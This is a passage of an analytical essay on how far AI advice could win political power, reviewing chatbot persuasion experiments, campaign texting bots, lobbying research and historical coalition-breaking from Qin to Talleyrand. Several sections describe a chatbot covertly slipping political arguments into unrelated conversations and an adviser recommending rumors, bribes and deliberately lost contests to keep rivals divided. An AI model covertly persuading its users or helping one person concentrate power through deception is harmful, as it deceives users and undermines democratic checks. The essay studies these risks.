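Weak models do not explain the result. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate survey experiment, single conversations with them about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The chatbot rarely argued with people, but that explains only part of the result. Among those it did argue with, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for arguments heard more than twice as many as the third with the fewest openings,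 but they were no more persuaded.

The hidden arguments were also short. The sentences that mentioned basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly. A user who has asked for help with a budget gives little thought to a remark about welfare policy, however good it is. A longer argument might work better, but users would notice it more easily. Even these short arguments made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

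The same kinds of model can therefore be very persuasive in one setting and hardly persuasive in another. Attention and opportunity seem to limit mass persuasion more than argument quality does. People rarely bring up elections with a chatbot themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, five weeks before the midterms. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 percent.

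This limit is much weaker in coalition talks. The leader of the 10-seat party will listen to the 20-seat leader for an hour because he needs to know what she is offering. But he knows the issues well and has held his views for years, and people as interested in politics as he is tend to be the hardest to persuade. A good argument might still help her, though probably less than a good offer.

### Close elections and stronger models

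Small effects can decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a fifth of voters use a chatbot that secretly favors one party, and it persuades 1 percent of those users to switch to that party from the other. This would change the overall margin by 0.4 percentage points and, in the earlier example of 50 districts, win the party about one more seat.

But doing this requires control of the chatbot, not just the ability to ask it for advice. The 1 percent figure is also on the high side, since Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on opinions about basic income. A company could try to tilt its chatbot on many subjects at once, and nobody has measured the combined effect over several years. Velez and colleagues point out that this would also give outside auditors more chances to detect the tilt.

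Large effects are more likely among undecided voters and voters with weak party ties. The chatbots had a much larger effect on how people said they would vote in Canada and Poland than in the United States, and the party leader's five-party country may be more like Canada and Poland. She would still have to get those voters to talk to a chatbot.

Models will also keep improving. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models of early 2025 would add 3.2 points to an average effect of 10.6. They found that training methods could matter more than size, so the gain might be larger. A better model might also find more natural openings or be more persuasive in 54 words. But if it still reached only 60 percent of its users, doubling its effect on those it reached would raise the shift from 0.034 to 0.068 standard deviations.

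### What a conversation costs

A campaign can pay to get people to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in their 2025 study and estimated the cost per vote, assuming that each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in their survey five weeks later. Ordinary Facebook-style ads from Meta brought in conversations for $3.68 each, including the cost of running the AI, or $74 per vote. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost per vote to $53. Recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, cost $48 per vote.

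They estimated that online video ads cost $100 per vote, more than the chatbot, but their comparison strongly favors the chatbot. It assumes that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect in real life, while an ad would keep only 1 percent. The median expert they consulted expected ads to keep about 14 percent, which would lower the cost of a vote won by ads to about $7. If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent, its votes would cost between $340 and $530 each. The chatbot probably would keep more of its effect than an ad, because people who choose to talk to it are paying attention, but nobody knows how much more.

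It would also run out of people to talk to. Reaching all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 American users would gain about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering payment, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes across the country.

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms used text messages as a cheaper way to start conversations with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person usually writes the first text and an AI takes over if the voter replies. By late October, CBS News reported that a growing number of campaigns were using systems that could hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", used one in his campaign as a Democrat in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia.

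Vector Political, one of the companies selling the service, told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. If each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, 30,000 of them would win about 1,500 votes, divided among all the company's clients. That could decide a very close local race. Some recipients may vote the other way out of irritation. One woman in Ohio told NPR that getting up to five political texts a day made her "super, super annoyed".

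Voters' replies to a campaign's chatbot may be more useful to the campaign than the votes the conversations win. The chatbots record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. A candidate who can't afford polls could give thousands of these conversations to an AI adviser and ask which of her policies people object to most. She would have to be cautious about the answer, because the few people willing to chat with a campaign's bot may not want the same things as everyone else.

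## Whether lobbying money and access buy policy

Parties that lose elections and companies that never take part in them can still try to influence the government. In Washington, many of them hire lobbyists, who advise clients on which officials to approach, what to ask for and how to word it, and make many of the approaches themselves. Lobbying is the closest thing we have to a market in expert political advice, so its record gives some idea of what the best human advisers can achieve.

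How successful lobbying looks depends on whether success means access, influence over details, or control of the outcome. Money clearly helps to buy access, but it is much harder to show that it buys outcomes. Suppose a solar company wants a tax credit. It gains access if its lobbyist gets half an hour to make her case to the chair of the committee that writes tax law. It influences a detail if she persuades the chair to extend a credit for three years when Congress was going to extend it for one. It controls the outcome if she wins a credit from a Congress that would otherwise have refused.

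### Getting a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment from the summer of 2013, when the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, had agreed to attend. The group chose at random whether its emails called these people "active political donors" or "concerned constituents". The emails did not say which candidates the donors had supported.

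Of the 64 offices that learned about the donations, eight (12.5 percent) offered a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, the most senior aide. Only three of the other 127 (2.4 percent) did. Roughly half the offices in each group agreed to a meeting of some kind, so donors got access to more senior people but not more meetings overall. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in senior meetings, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only 11 of them.

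This suggests that an AI that only gives advice could help a group gain access, because a few words in an email changed who came to the meeting. But CREDO could use those words only because it had a dozen willing donors in each district. The experiment also shows very little about policy. Nine representatives signed on as sponsors of the bill during the study, the same share in both groups, and Congress never voted on it.

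### Contacts or expertise?

Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that when a senator leaves office, lobbyists who once worked for that senator immediately bring in 24 percent less revenue, even though their expertise hasn't changed. Their revenue stays lower for a long time, and the fall is larger when the senator was more senior.

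When the senator left office, the lobbyist may have lost more than access to him. She also knew how he thought and whose opinion he trusted, and that knowledge lost its value the same day. An AI could work out some of it from his speeches and votes. The 76 percent of her revenue that remained doesn't measure the value of her expertise, since she probably knows other politicians too.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared contacts with expertise more directly. They found that when politicians move to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them tend to follow and take up the new committees' subjects. A health policy specialist would be unlikely to move to defense if clients paid her mainly for her knowledge of health. But they also found a group of experts whom even politicians of the opposing party listened to. Lobbyists earned a more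 consistent premium for connections than for expertise. In an earlier version, which used lobbyists' campaign donations to identify their connections, the premium for knowing many politicians was considerably larger.

An AI could supply much of the expertise by reading every relevant law, estimating what a proposal would cost and drafting an answer to each objection, but it would lack the contacts a lobbyist made during years in a senator's office. If good analysis becomes cheap for everyone, lobbyists with the right contacts may be able to charge even more, because contacts will be scarcer than analysis. However, lobbyists' fees only show what clients are willing to pay for, and clients may be wrong about what changes policy.

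### What happened to 98 issues

Famous lobbying victories give a misleading picture because campaigns that achieve nothing rarely make the news. To include the failures, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, picked lobbying organizations at random, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue that had crossed their desk. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees that Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

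The researchers counted everyone who wanted the same result as one side and added up each side's resources. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 percent of the issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions got its way on 47 percent. Whether a side was defending the existing policy predicted the outcome much better. After four years, policy had not changed at all on about 60 percent of the issues.

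Supporters of a proposal first have to get officials' attention and then get it through many stages, and opponents can stop it at any of them. Opponents also tend to agree that they want no change, whereas on 22 of the issues the people who wanted change were split into rival sides. American farm groups spent years trying to open up trade with Cuba, and from 2001 they had their bill reintroduced in each Congress, but it never came close to passing. When policy did change, though, major changes were more than twice as common as modest ones over four years.

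The richer sides' money may have been useful despite their near-even record, because it may have offset their opponents' spending. Suppose a company spends $1 million to promote a rule that would cost its rivals $50 million, and the rivals spend $1 million to stop it. If the two efforts cancel out, the rule's chances are the same as if neither side had spent anything, but either side would have hurt itself by staying out. Baumgartner and colleagues found that well-funded campaigns for change often faced well-funded opposition, with a correlation of about 0.4 between the two sides' resources.

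Rich and poor groups also often worked together. When telephone companies tried to abolish a 3 percent federal tax, they paid for the whole campaign but recruited dozens of citizens' groups to give it "a human face". Some represented Mexican Americans, who said they had some of the highest long-distance bills in the country. The campaign failed. Because everyone on a side wins or loses together, such alliances weaken any link between a group's own wealth and its success.

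One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of the status quo had the advantage on seven of these and won six, while those seeking change had it on 12 and won five. After allowing for other factors, Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that moving a side seeking change from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resources relative to its opponents raised its chance of getting at least some change within two years from 17 to 32 percent. They found no significant effect after four years.

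Better advice might work like extra money that rivals fail to match, and rivals couldn't find it in a spending report. But Baumgartner and colleagues think groups decide whether to join a fight partly by judging whether the other side is likely to succeed. A well-advised campaign could therefore provoke as much opposition as an expensive one once it seemed likely to win.

### Why companies don't spend more

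In 1972, when American campaigns cost about $200 million, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in politics, given how much government decisions are worth. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that the puzzle remained. Candidates, parties and other organizations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year.

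The sugar industry is an extreme case. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that without its contributions, the industry would have lost a 1985 House vote 203–210 instead of winning it 267–146. It had given about $192,000 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If such returns were common, companies would compete to give more. Yet about 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, a fund through which companies and unions give to candidates. Only 4 percent of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit of $10,000.

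Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that contributions buy very few votes in Congress. They surveyed nearly 40 earlier studies and found that, in three-quarters of the tests, contributions either had no significant effect or seemed to reduce support. They also scored House members from 0 to 100 on how often they voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees moved a member's score by at most 2 points, while replacing the member with one from the other party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member's scores across years, the effect of contributions disappeared.

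Most of the campaign money in the 2000 elections came from individuals. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, far too little for any of them to expect a favor. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that people give to campaigns for much the same reasons they give to charity.

These figures predate 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision let outside groups spend unlimited sums on elections. Such groups spent more than $1 billion in 2012, according to Kalla and Broockman, though even that was tiny compared with the federal budget. A bigger weakness is that votes in Congress may not reveal influence over details. Most proposals never reach a vote, and lobbyists have had months to work on the wording of those that do.

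### Small effects on valuable clauses

In 2008, a bill to promote American energy production failed in Congress. One of its provisions extended a tax credit for solar power, and Congress later put that provision into the law that rescued the financial industry. Anyone counting bills would have recorded a defeat for the solar companies, although they got the extension they wanted.

To avoid this mistake, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) followed individual policies from bill to bill. Kang used software to match similar sections of text and identified 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. Energy companies and their associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years. Kang grouped the main spenders into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy) and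 modeled how much each would spend, given what the others were likely to do.

Kang found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law. A coalition with no opposition would have to spend at least $3 million to raise a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points. Rival lobbies cancelled out about 20 percent of one another's direct effects, and the average net change in a policy's chances was only 0.05 percentage points. The effects would have been very small even without this cancellation, so it is not the main reason for the weak results.

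Lobbying still paid well. The average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, so raising the chance of winning it by 1.2 percentage points was worth about $6 million, twice what it cost. Kang estimates average returns of 137 to 152 percent. This largely explains Tullock's puzzle, because policies are worth a great deal but each dollar of lobbying barely changes the chance of winning one, which keeps returns good but not extreme.

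Kang's estimates depend heavily on her model. Organizations report their total lobbying spending but not how much they spent on each policy, so she assumed that the coalitions divided their money to serve their interests best. If they often wasted it, the true effect of well-spent money could be larger.

### Quiet issues and public fights

A solar tax credit might cost each taxpayer a few dollars while earning one company millions. The company has good reason to study every word of the provision, and almost nobody else does. Officials also face hundreds of technical questions and need help from people who understand the details. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls this "quiet politics" and argues that business usually does best when voters aren't paying attention, because politicians then defer to its expertise. An AI adviser would be most useful on these issues, since a better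 draft or a more convincing cost estimate can settle a question that few others are following.

Expertise matters less once an issue becomes a public fight. When Congress debated permanent trade relations with China in 2000, opponents had the help of the House Democrats' vote-gathering organization. Supporters won with the backing of the White House, three former presidents, most of the business lobby, and the House and Senate Republicans. Broad business issues tend to become public fights like this one. Baumgartner and colleagues cite Mark Smith's finding that the Chamber of Commerce was largely unable to get what it wanted. The issues that unite all its members, such as labor law and workplace safety, also unite unions and consumer groups against the Chamber.

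But obscure issues are not easy to win either. In the 98 cases, policy changed about as often on them as on well-known issues. An obscure proposal may have few enemies, but it has trouble getting anyone in Congress to spend time on it. Health professionals worked for many years to have standard insurance cover hearing tests for newborns, but what they got, in 1999, was 22 grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each.

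### Do the rich get their way?

The best-known evidence that elites control policy comes from a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared what Americans at different incomes wanted on 1,779 proposed policies, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, with what the government did over the next four years. Bashir (2015), a critic of the study, quotes their conclusion that economic elites and business groups have "substantial independent impacts" on policy, while average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

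The main difficulty is that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, so few cases can separate their influence. In 2017 the political scientists Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on 185 of the 1,779 policies. The rich got their way on 53 percent of these and the middle on 47 percent. Defenders of the original finding can reply that people who win only when the rich agree with them have no influence of their own.

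Even if Gilens and Page are right, we can't infer much from their result about the value of advice. Rich people might get the policies they want because they hire better lobbyists, because many politicians are rich themselves, or because rich people and politicians went to the same schools and came to believe the same things.

### The AI industry in 2026

*Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico report that Democratic consultants were privately telling candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI regulation in the months before the US midterm elections. The consultants feared that technology groups would otherwise spend huge sums against those candidates. The advice came from strategists in three of the most important House races.

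If the candidates followed it, the industry may have gained their silence without spending anything in their districts. Studies that count only the money spent would miss this. Kalla and Broockman compare such studies to a police force that decides guns matter little in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. The candidates may have feared the spending more than they needed to, since campaign ads usually win few votes, but in a close race staying quiet about AI probably seemed an easy way to avoid the risk.

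On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. They sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. Persuasion usually works better on ballot measures than in general elections, so a skilled, well-funded campaign had a reasonable chance of winning. A candidate can avoid talking about AI regulation, but the industry could not avoid the issue of data centers once it was on the ballot, and residents did not need an expert to decide whether they wanted one nearby.

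The two cases are hard to compare directly because the consultants were worried about federal regulation, while the voters were deciding what to allow in their own towns. Ballot measures are also most likely in places where opposition is already strong. Still, the contrast fits the evidence from lobbying, where money and expertise do more to keep an issue out of public attention than to win it once the public has taken a side.

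### Better lobbying with the same connections

A client with a far better adviser than any of her rivals, but no more money or contacts than before, could choose more wisely which policies to fight over. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that a side seeking change had a 24 percent chance of getting some within two years if the president's administration was not defending the existing policy, but only 6 percent if it was. Good lobbyists already know to avoid a fight with the White House, but a superhuman adviser might also foresee which fights the White House would join before it had decided.

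The adviser could also improve the proposal itself by searching thousands of pages for a bill that could include her clause, as the bailout law included the solar credit, or by finding an unlikely ally whose members would benefit from it. If this doubled the effect of her spending in Kang's model, $3 million would raise a policy's chances by 2.4 points instead of 1.2. For a policy worth $500 million, the extra 1.2 points would add $6 million in expected value. But a policy that started with the average 8.4 percent chance of becoming law would still have only a 10.8 percent chance.

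The adviser could tell her which former aide would get her a meeting with the committee chair, but she would still have to hire him or spend years building a relationship of her own. Even if the chair liked her draft, it would need votes from colleagues who have parties and voters to satisfy.

Holding office makes a much larger difference than lobbying resources. In the 98 cases, the estimated chance that an existing policy would survive two years was 88 percent if the administration was not trying to change it and 29 percent if it was. Some of this gap may arise because presidents attempt changes they expect to achieve, but no lobby's resources had a comparable effect. Advice that won the leader of the 20-seat party the vote for prime minister would therefore probably do more for her policies than years of advice on lobbying whoever held the job.

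## When rivals combine against a repeated winner

Once the leader of the 20-seat party is prime minister, her rivals have a reason to work together. Her party has only 20 votes, and the other four have 80. If they all refused to support her, she would lose every vote, however good her advice was. Perfect play guarantees at least a draw in noughts and crosses, but it guarantees nothing to a player without a majority when a united majority decides the outcome, as in the three-party contest over the 30 million fund. Her adviser therefore has to prevent a counter-coalition, an alliance that rivals form to stop someone who is winning too much.

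Strategic advice has to keep a winner's rivals divided each time she competes. If they have a one-in-ten chance of uniting in each contest, and she loses whenever they do and wins otherwise, her chance of winning ten in a row is about 35 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, their chance of uniting would have to fall to about one in a hundred.

### Do rivals unite on their own?

Scholars have studied this question most closely among states, which have no government above them to stop a conqueror. According to balance-of-power theory, states stop conquerors themselves. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who gave the theory its best-known form in 1979, argued that states want above all to survive, so when one grows strong enough to dominate the rest, the others ally against it or build up their own strength. They may also copy the leading state's methods, which for the party leader's rivals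 would mean getting an equally good adviser.

In *The origins of alliances*, Walt proposed a different version, balance-of-threat theory, after studying alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He found that states joined forces against a threatening power more often than they sided with it, and that foreign aid and shared ideology mattered less than the threat. He argued that the threat a state poses depends on its power, its distance from others, its ability to attack and its apparent intentions. Only apparent intentions are easy to change with words, so if Walt is right, an adviser's best hope is to make its client look harmless.

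Whether rivals combine also depends on what the leading power wants. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) argues that the theory fits Europe, where strong land powers wanted their neighbors' territory, but not the world's leading sea powers, which cared more about access to markets. That would explain why no alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War. A party leader might likewise provoke less resistance by getting her policies adopted than by taking her rivals' seats.

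Rivals may have combined against dominant states more reliably in Europe than elsewhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of older and non-European systems of states, including those around Assyria, Rome and ancient India, and reports that a single state came to dominate "over and over again". Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* summarizes a review of four books on the subject. The review concluded that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, though a weak version might survive. This is good evidence that rivals often fail to unite in time, but much weaker evidence that anyone could win by advice alone, because the states that came to dominate had armies.

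### How Qin kept six rivals apart

The most useful case is ancient China, where the state of Qin conquered all its rivals by 221 BC. Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), counted 51 wars that Qin started against or among the great powers from 356 BC onward. Its rivals responded jointly to only eight of them. Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances, and the other three defeated Qin but didn't stop its rise.

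The six rivals knew they could unite, and diplomats urged them to do so from the 330s BC. But they also wanted one another's land, and more than a quarter of the period's great-power wars were among the six. "Even blood brothers fight over money," the strategist Zhang Yi told Qin's king. For decades it was also unclear which state was most dangerous. Qi looked stronger than Qin until 288 BC, and Qin helped to turn the others against Qi. An alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC, which left Qin as the obvious threat, but by then most of the others were too weak to resist.

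Some of Qin's methods required hardly any resources. In 312 BC it was weaker than either Qi or Chu, which were allies. Qin's king offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory to abandon the alliance, but handed over only 6 after Chu did so. Chu attacked twice in revenge and lost badly, and Qi did not intervene. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from the state of Wei defeated Qin. Qin bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumor that the general wanted the throne, Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart. Qin had been deceiving its neighbors for almost a century by then, but the rumor may have worked because the king heard it from his own officials.

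Still, Hui considers Qin's reforms more important than its tricks. Qin drafted its whole male population, taxed almost everything above subsistence and replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit. Chu's revenge would have ended differently if Qin's army had been weak. The tricks kept Qin from having to fight all its rivals at once, but it still needed a strong army to take their land.

### Why resistance fails

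Stopping a dominant state benefits all its rivals, including those that do nothing, so each would like the others to do the fighting. Scholars call this buck-passing. Kaufman and colleagues explain that distant states are especially likely to do it, because the leading state's neighbors are in more danger and can resist more easily. Weak states may join the leading one in the hope of milder treatment or a share of the gains. Even a state that wants to resist may misjudge the threat, and helping to bring down one dangerous power can let another rise.

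Some states can't respond well because they are divided at home. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller calls it "underbalancing" when a state ignores a clear danger or reacts too weakly. He traces it to leaders who disagree about the threat or fight one another, divided societies, and governments that fear losing power. His cases include Britain and France between the world wars. Political parties have the same weaknesses. The head of the 15-seat party may see what the prime minister is doing but be unable to join the 30-seat party against her because half his members would quit.

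The leading power can encourage all of this by offering concessions to some potential enemies so that they stay out of an alliance with the rest. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, calls this a wedge strategy. Before invading Poland in 1939, Germany won over the Soviet Union this way, largely by offering it land that belonged to other countries. Britain tried something similar with Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy entered the war on Germany's side in 1940. In *The Power to Divide*, Crawford (2022) argues that such offers work best when they are credible. He also thinks rewards work better than threats, which can push enemies closer together, although Izumikawa finds many historical exceptions.

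### Five rivals and one leader

A numerical example makes free riding, reassurance and rumor easier to compare. A leader faces five rivals. Each time she wins, she takes 10 from each of them, or 50 in all. She loses if at least three rivals join forces, but each rival who joins gives up 4, even if the group fails.

If nobody joins, each rival loses 10. A rival that joined alone would lose 14, so nobody wants to be the first. If exactly three join, each member loses only 4. A member who left would let the leader win and would lose 10, so all three stay. The other two lose nothing and have no reason to join. These are the only two stable fixed arrangements. With more than three members, any of them could avoid losing 4 by leaving. With one or two, each member loses 14 and would lose only 10 by leaving.

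All five rivals are better off when three join, but each would rather be one of the two who don't. Joining helps a rival only if exactly two of the other four join, because the group fails if fewer do and succeeds without that rival if more do. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of this is above 40 percent, since 40 percent of 10 is 4. If each of the others joins independently with probability p, the chance that exactly two do is 6p²(1 − p)². This is never more than 37.5 percent, so rivals who can only guess whether the others will join will not resist at all.

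They become much more willing as the stakes rise.

| Loss each rival avoids if the group succeeds | Chance of being the deciding member that makes joining worthwhile | Lowest probability of joining that a rival must expect from each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | None is enough |
| 20 | 20% | 24% |
| 50 | 8% | 13% |
| 100 | 4% | 9% |

The last row describes rivals who expect the leader to beat them ten more times and think that one united effort would end the series. They will act on a faint hope that others will too. This is why winning repeatedly is so much more dangerous than winning once. (A rival that is nearly certain the others will join stays out in every row and lets them do the work.)

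One response the leader's adviser can recommend is buying rivals off. A member of the group of three loses 4 by staying and 10 by leaving, so a payment of slightly more than 6 is enough to make it leave. But one of the two outsiders would then gain by taking its place. To prevent that, the leader has to pay three of the five rivals, which costs a little over 18 and leaves her almost 32 of her 50. If the rivals look ten contests ahead, each payment has to exceed 96, and she must give back about 58 percent of her winnings instead of 36 percent. The rivals also have to believe she will pay, which is less likely if she has previously promised 600 and delivered 6.

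The leader gives up less by reassuring its rivals. A rival that expects to lose less than 4 will not join a coalition against the leader, even if it would be the deciding member. The leader could therefore take only 3 from each rival, for a total of 15, or take 10 from each and convince them that it will not do so again, which works only until the next contest.

A rumor may be the easiest way to break up the coalition, because it only has to make fairly reliable partners seem slightly less so. If no outsider would replace a member that left, each of the three members will stay only if it sees at least a 40 percent chance that both of the others will. A member that thinks each partner is 70 percent likely to stay puts that chance at 49 percent, so it stays. If a rumor lowers both estimates to 60 percent, the chance drops to 36 percent and the member leaves.

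The rivals can protect themselves by each signing a pledge to join only if at least two others sign. Nobody then risks paying 4 for a failed effort, but some may still hold back and hope that others sign. A pledge that takes effect only if all five sign would solve that problem, because every signature would be needed. However, the leader could defeat it by paying a single rival a little more than 6. The safest wording therefore depends on whether rivals holding back or the leader's bribes are the greater risk.

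### Parties that shut out a rival

In the 100-seat parliament, the 30-seat and 25-seat parties would be enough to block the prime minister if they could stand to work together. They could vote against her without agreeing on a government.

Parties that dislike each other can combine quickly against a common rival when the threat is clear and cooperating requires little sacrifice. In France's 2024 parliamentary election, the National Rally led after the first round. More than 200 candidates from other parties withdrew within two days to avoid splitting the vote against it, and the National Rally finished third in seats. Most of them had come third in their districts and had little chance of winning, so they gave up little. They also had a fixed deadline and a simple rule for who should stand down.

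Such agreements can last. Other Italian parties kept the Communists out of every cabinet from 1947 until the party dissolved in 1991, even though it won 34 percent of the vote in 1976. But in both countries, parties excluded a rival mainly because of what it stood for. A prime minister who won exceptionally often but had ordinary policies might alarm rivals less, at least at first.

### Ganging up on the best hunter

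Some evidence suggests that people resist dominance itself. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Boehm (1999) found that the weak in small hunter-gatherer bands unite to keep the strong from ruling them. They start with criticism and ridicule, and may go on to shun or even kill someone who tries to rule. The Netsilik of Arctic Canada once executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them.

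The !Kung of the Kalahari usually act long before that point. A man who has killed a large animal is expected to say that he saw nothing, or "maybe just a tiny one", and the people who help him carry it home complain about having to haul a pile of bones. One !Kung healer said that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, and that the mockery will "cool his heart". The owner of the first arrow that hit the animal gets the credit for the kill and the duty of sharing out the meat. Because the men often trade arrows, someone other than the best hunter frequently shares out the meat he provides.

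In terms of the five-rival example, the !Kung have made joining take almost no effort or risk. A joke is easy to make, everyone hears it, and the group makes it before the hunter has any power to take revenge.

Boehm acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Several hundred studies of such societies contain only a few detailed accounts of a group confronting someone who tried to dominate it, partly because researchers seldom stayed longer than a year or two. The bands he describes were also small enough for everyone to know what everyone else was doing. Over the past five thousand years, most people have lived in larger societies under chiefs, kings or other rulers, so the habit of resisting has often disappeared as societies grew. A parliament's party leaders are few and watch one another closely, and in that respect they resemble a band more than a kingdom.

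### Resistance without understanding

The !Kung don't need to know why one man hunts better than the rest to limit what he gains from it. Political rivals might not need to understand the prime minister's methods either. If five leaders were equally able, one of them would win three contests in a row by luck about once in 25 tries, but five in a row only once in 625. After five wins, her rivals would have good reason to suspect more than luck, even if they had never heard of her adviser. The adviser might tell her to lose some unimportant contests on purpose, which would help disguise her skill, but she couldn't hide winning the premiership.

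The simplest response is to stop dealing with the prime minister. Boehm describes how he offended a Navajo medicine man by giving him a watermelon too soon after arriving, which seemed aggressive. The man never argued about it, but he was away from home every time Boehm came back. A party leader who won't meet the prime minister can't fall for her arguments or reveal his fears to her, though he also loses any deal that would have helped them both. In the port example, a southern town that refused to negotiate would give up 15 million a year. If there are several parties, one that refuses alone may only make itself easier to leave out.

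Changing the rules is often more effective. Once a year, the citizens of ancient Athens could decide to hold a vote on exiling someone for ten years. They did not have to accuse him of anything, so nobody had to explain how he had become too powerful. A modern parliament could limit prime ministers to two years or choose its committee chairs by lot. The repeated winner's rivals might agree on such a rule more easily than on a government, because they would not have to decide who gets which ministry. They would still need a majority to pass it, and she would have time to divide them first.

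Rivals who don't know how the prime minister wins could target the wrong person or practice. They might remove her and then find that her adviser is working for her successor, or ban secret meetings when her advantage comes from predicting their votes. The Athenians made a similar mistake in about 416 BC, when they seemed likely to exile either Alcibiades or Nicias, the city's two leading politicians. The two combined their followers and got a third man, Hyperbolus, exiled instead.

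### Which grows faster, the lead or the alarm?

Dividing rivals may be the political task that a better adviser would improve most. It depends on knowing what each rival wants, whom it distrusts and what it would accept in return for leaving the alliance, and it can take only a few well-timed words. The attacker also has the easier job, because she can detach three rivals one at a time, while they must all hold together. But nobody has tested whether an AI can split an alliance of people who know each other well. The closest experiment, the Diplomacy test with an isolated Turkey, used one small model for all six opponents. The rivals can consult advisers too, and even a mediocre one would suggest making a conditional pledge and checking who benefits from a rumor.

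Each success makes a prime minister's next one harder, because it gives her rivals more evidence of her advantage and a larger future loss to prevent. In the Diplomacy games between language models, players usually became less friendly toward any player that was gaining territory. A prime minister who shares her gains generously could slow this reaction, but she would keep less of what she wins.

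The outcome probably depends on whether each of the prime minister's wins makes the next one easier. Each of Qin's conquests brought it land, taxes and recruits, and left a rival with less of all three, so its diplomats had to keep the others apart only until they were too weak to threaten it. The 30-seat party still has 30 seats after losing ten votes in a row, and it can try again on the eleventh. Unless the prime minister can use her victories to weaken her opponents permanently, her adviser has to keep them divided for as long as she wants to govern.

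## Bismarck, Talleyrand and the Medici

A few people in European history are famous for keeping powerful rivals divided. The French diplomat Talleyrand did so for about two months in 1815, the Prussian minister Otto von Bismarck for more than two decades, and the Medici banking family for sixty years in Florence. Their careers are the closest thing we have to a test of what exceptional political skill can do. But Talleyrand also had a large country behind him, Bismarck had an army, and the Medici had a bank, so we can't tell from their success alone how much their skill added.

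### Talleyrand joins the winners

In the spring of 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia defeated Napoleon and restored the French king, Louis XVIII. Their ministers met in Vienna that September to redraw Europe's borders. On the 22nd they agreed to settle the territorial questions among themselves and to tell France and Spain afterwards. Talleyrand, now Louis's foreign minister, arrived the next evening.

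Talleyrand began with an argument about procedure. When the four ministers showed him a document that called their countries "Allies", he refused to discuss it, because the war was over. He also argued that only the eight countries that had signed the peace treaty, France among them, had the right to prepare the congress. The ministers withdrew the document, and the eight countries became the official steering committee. He had won this with words alone, but the gain was small because the four went on making the important decisions without him.

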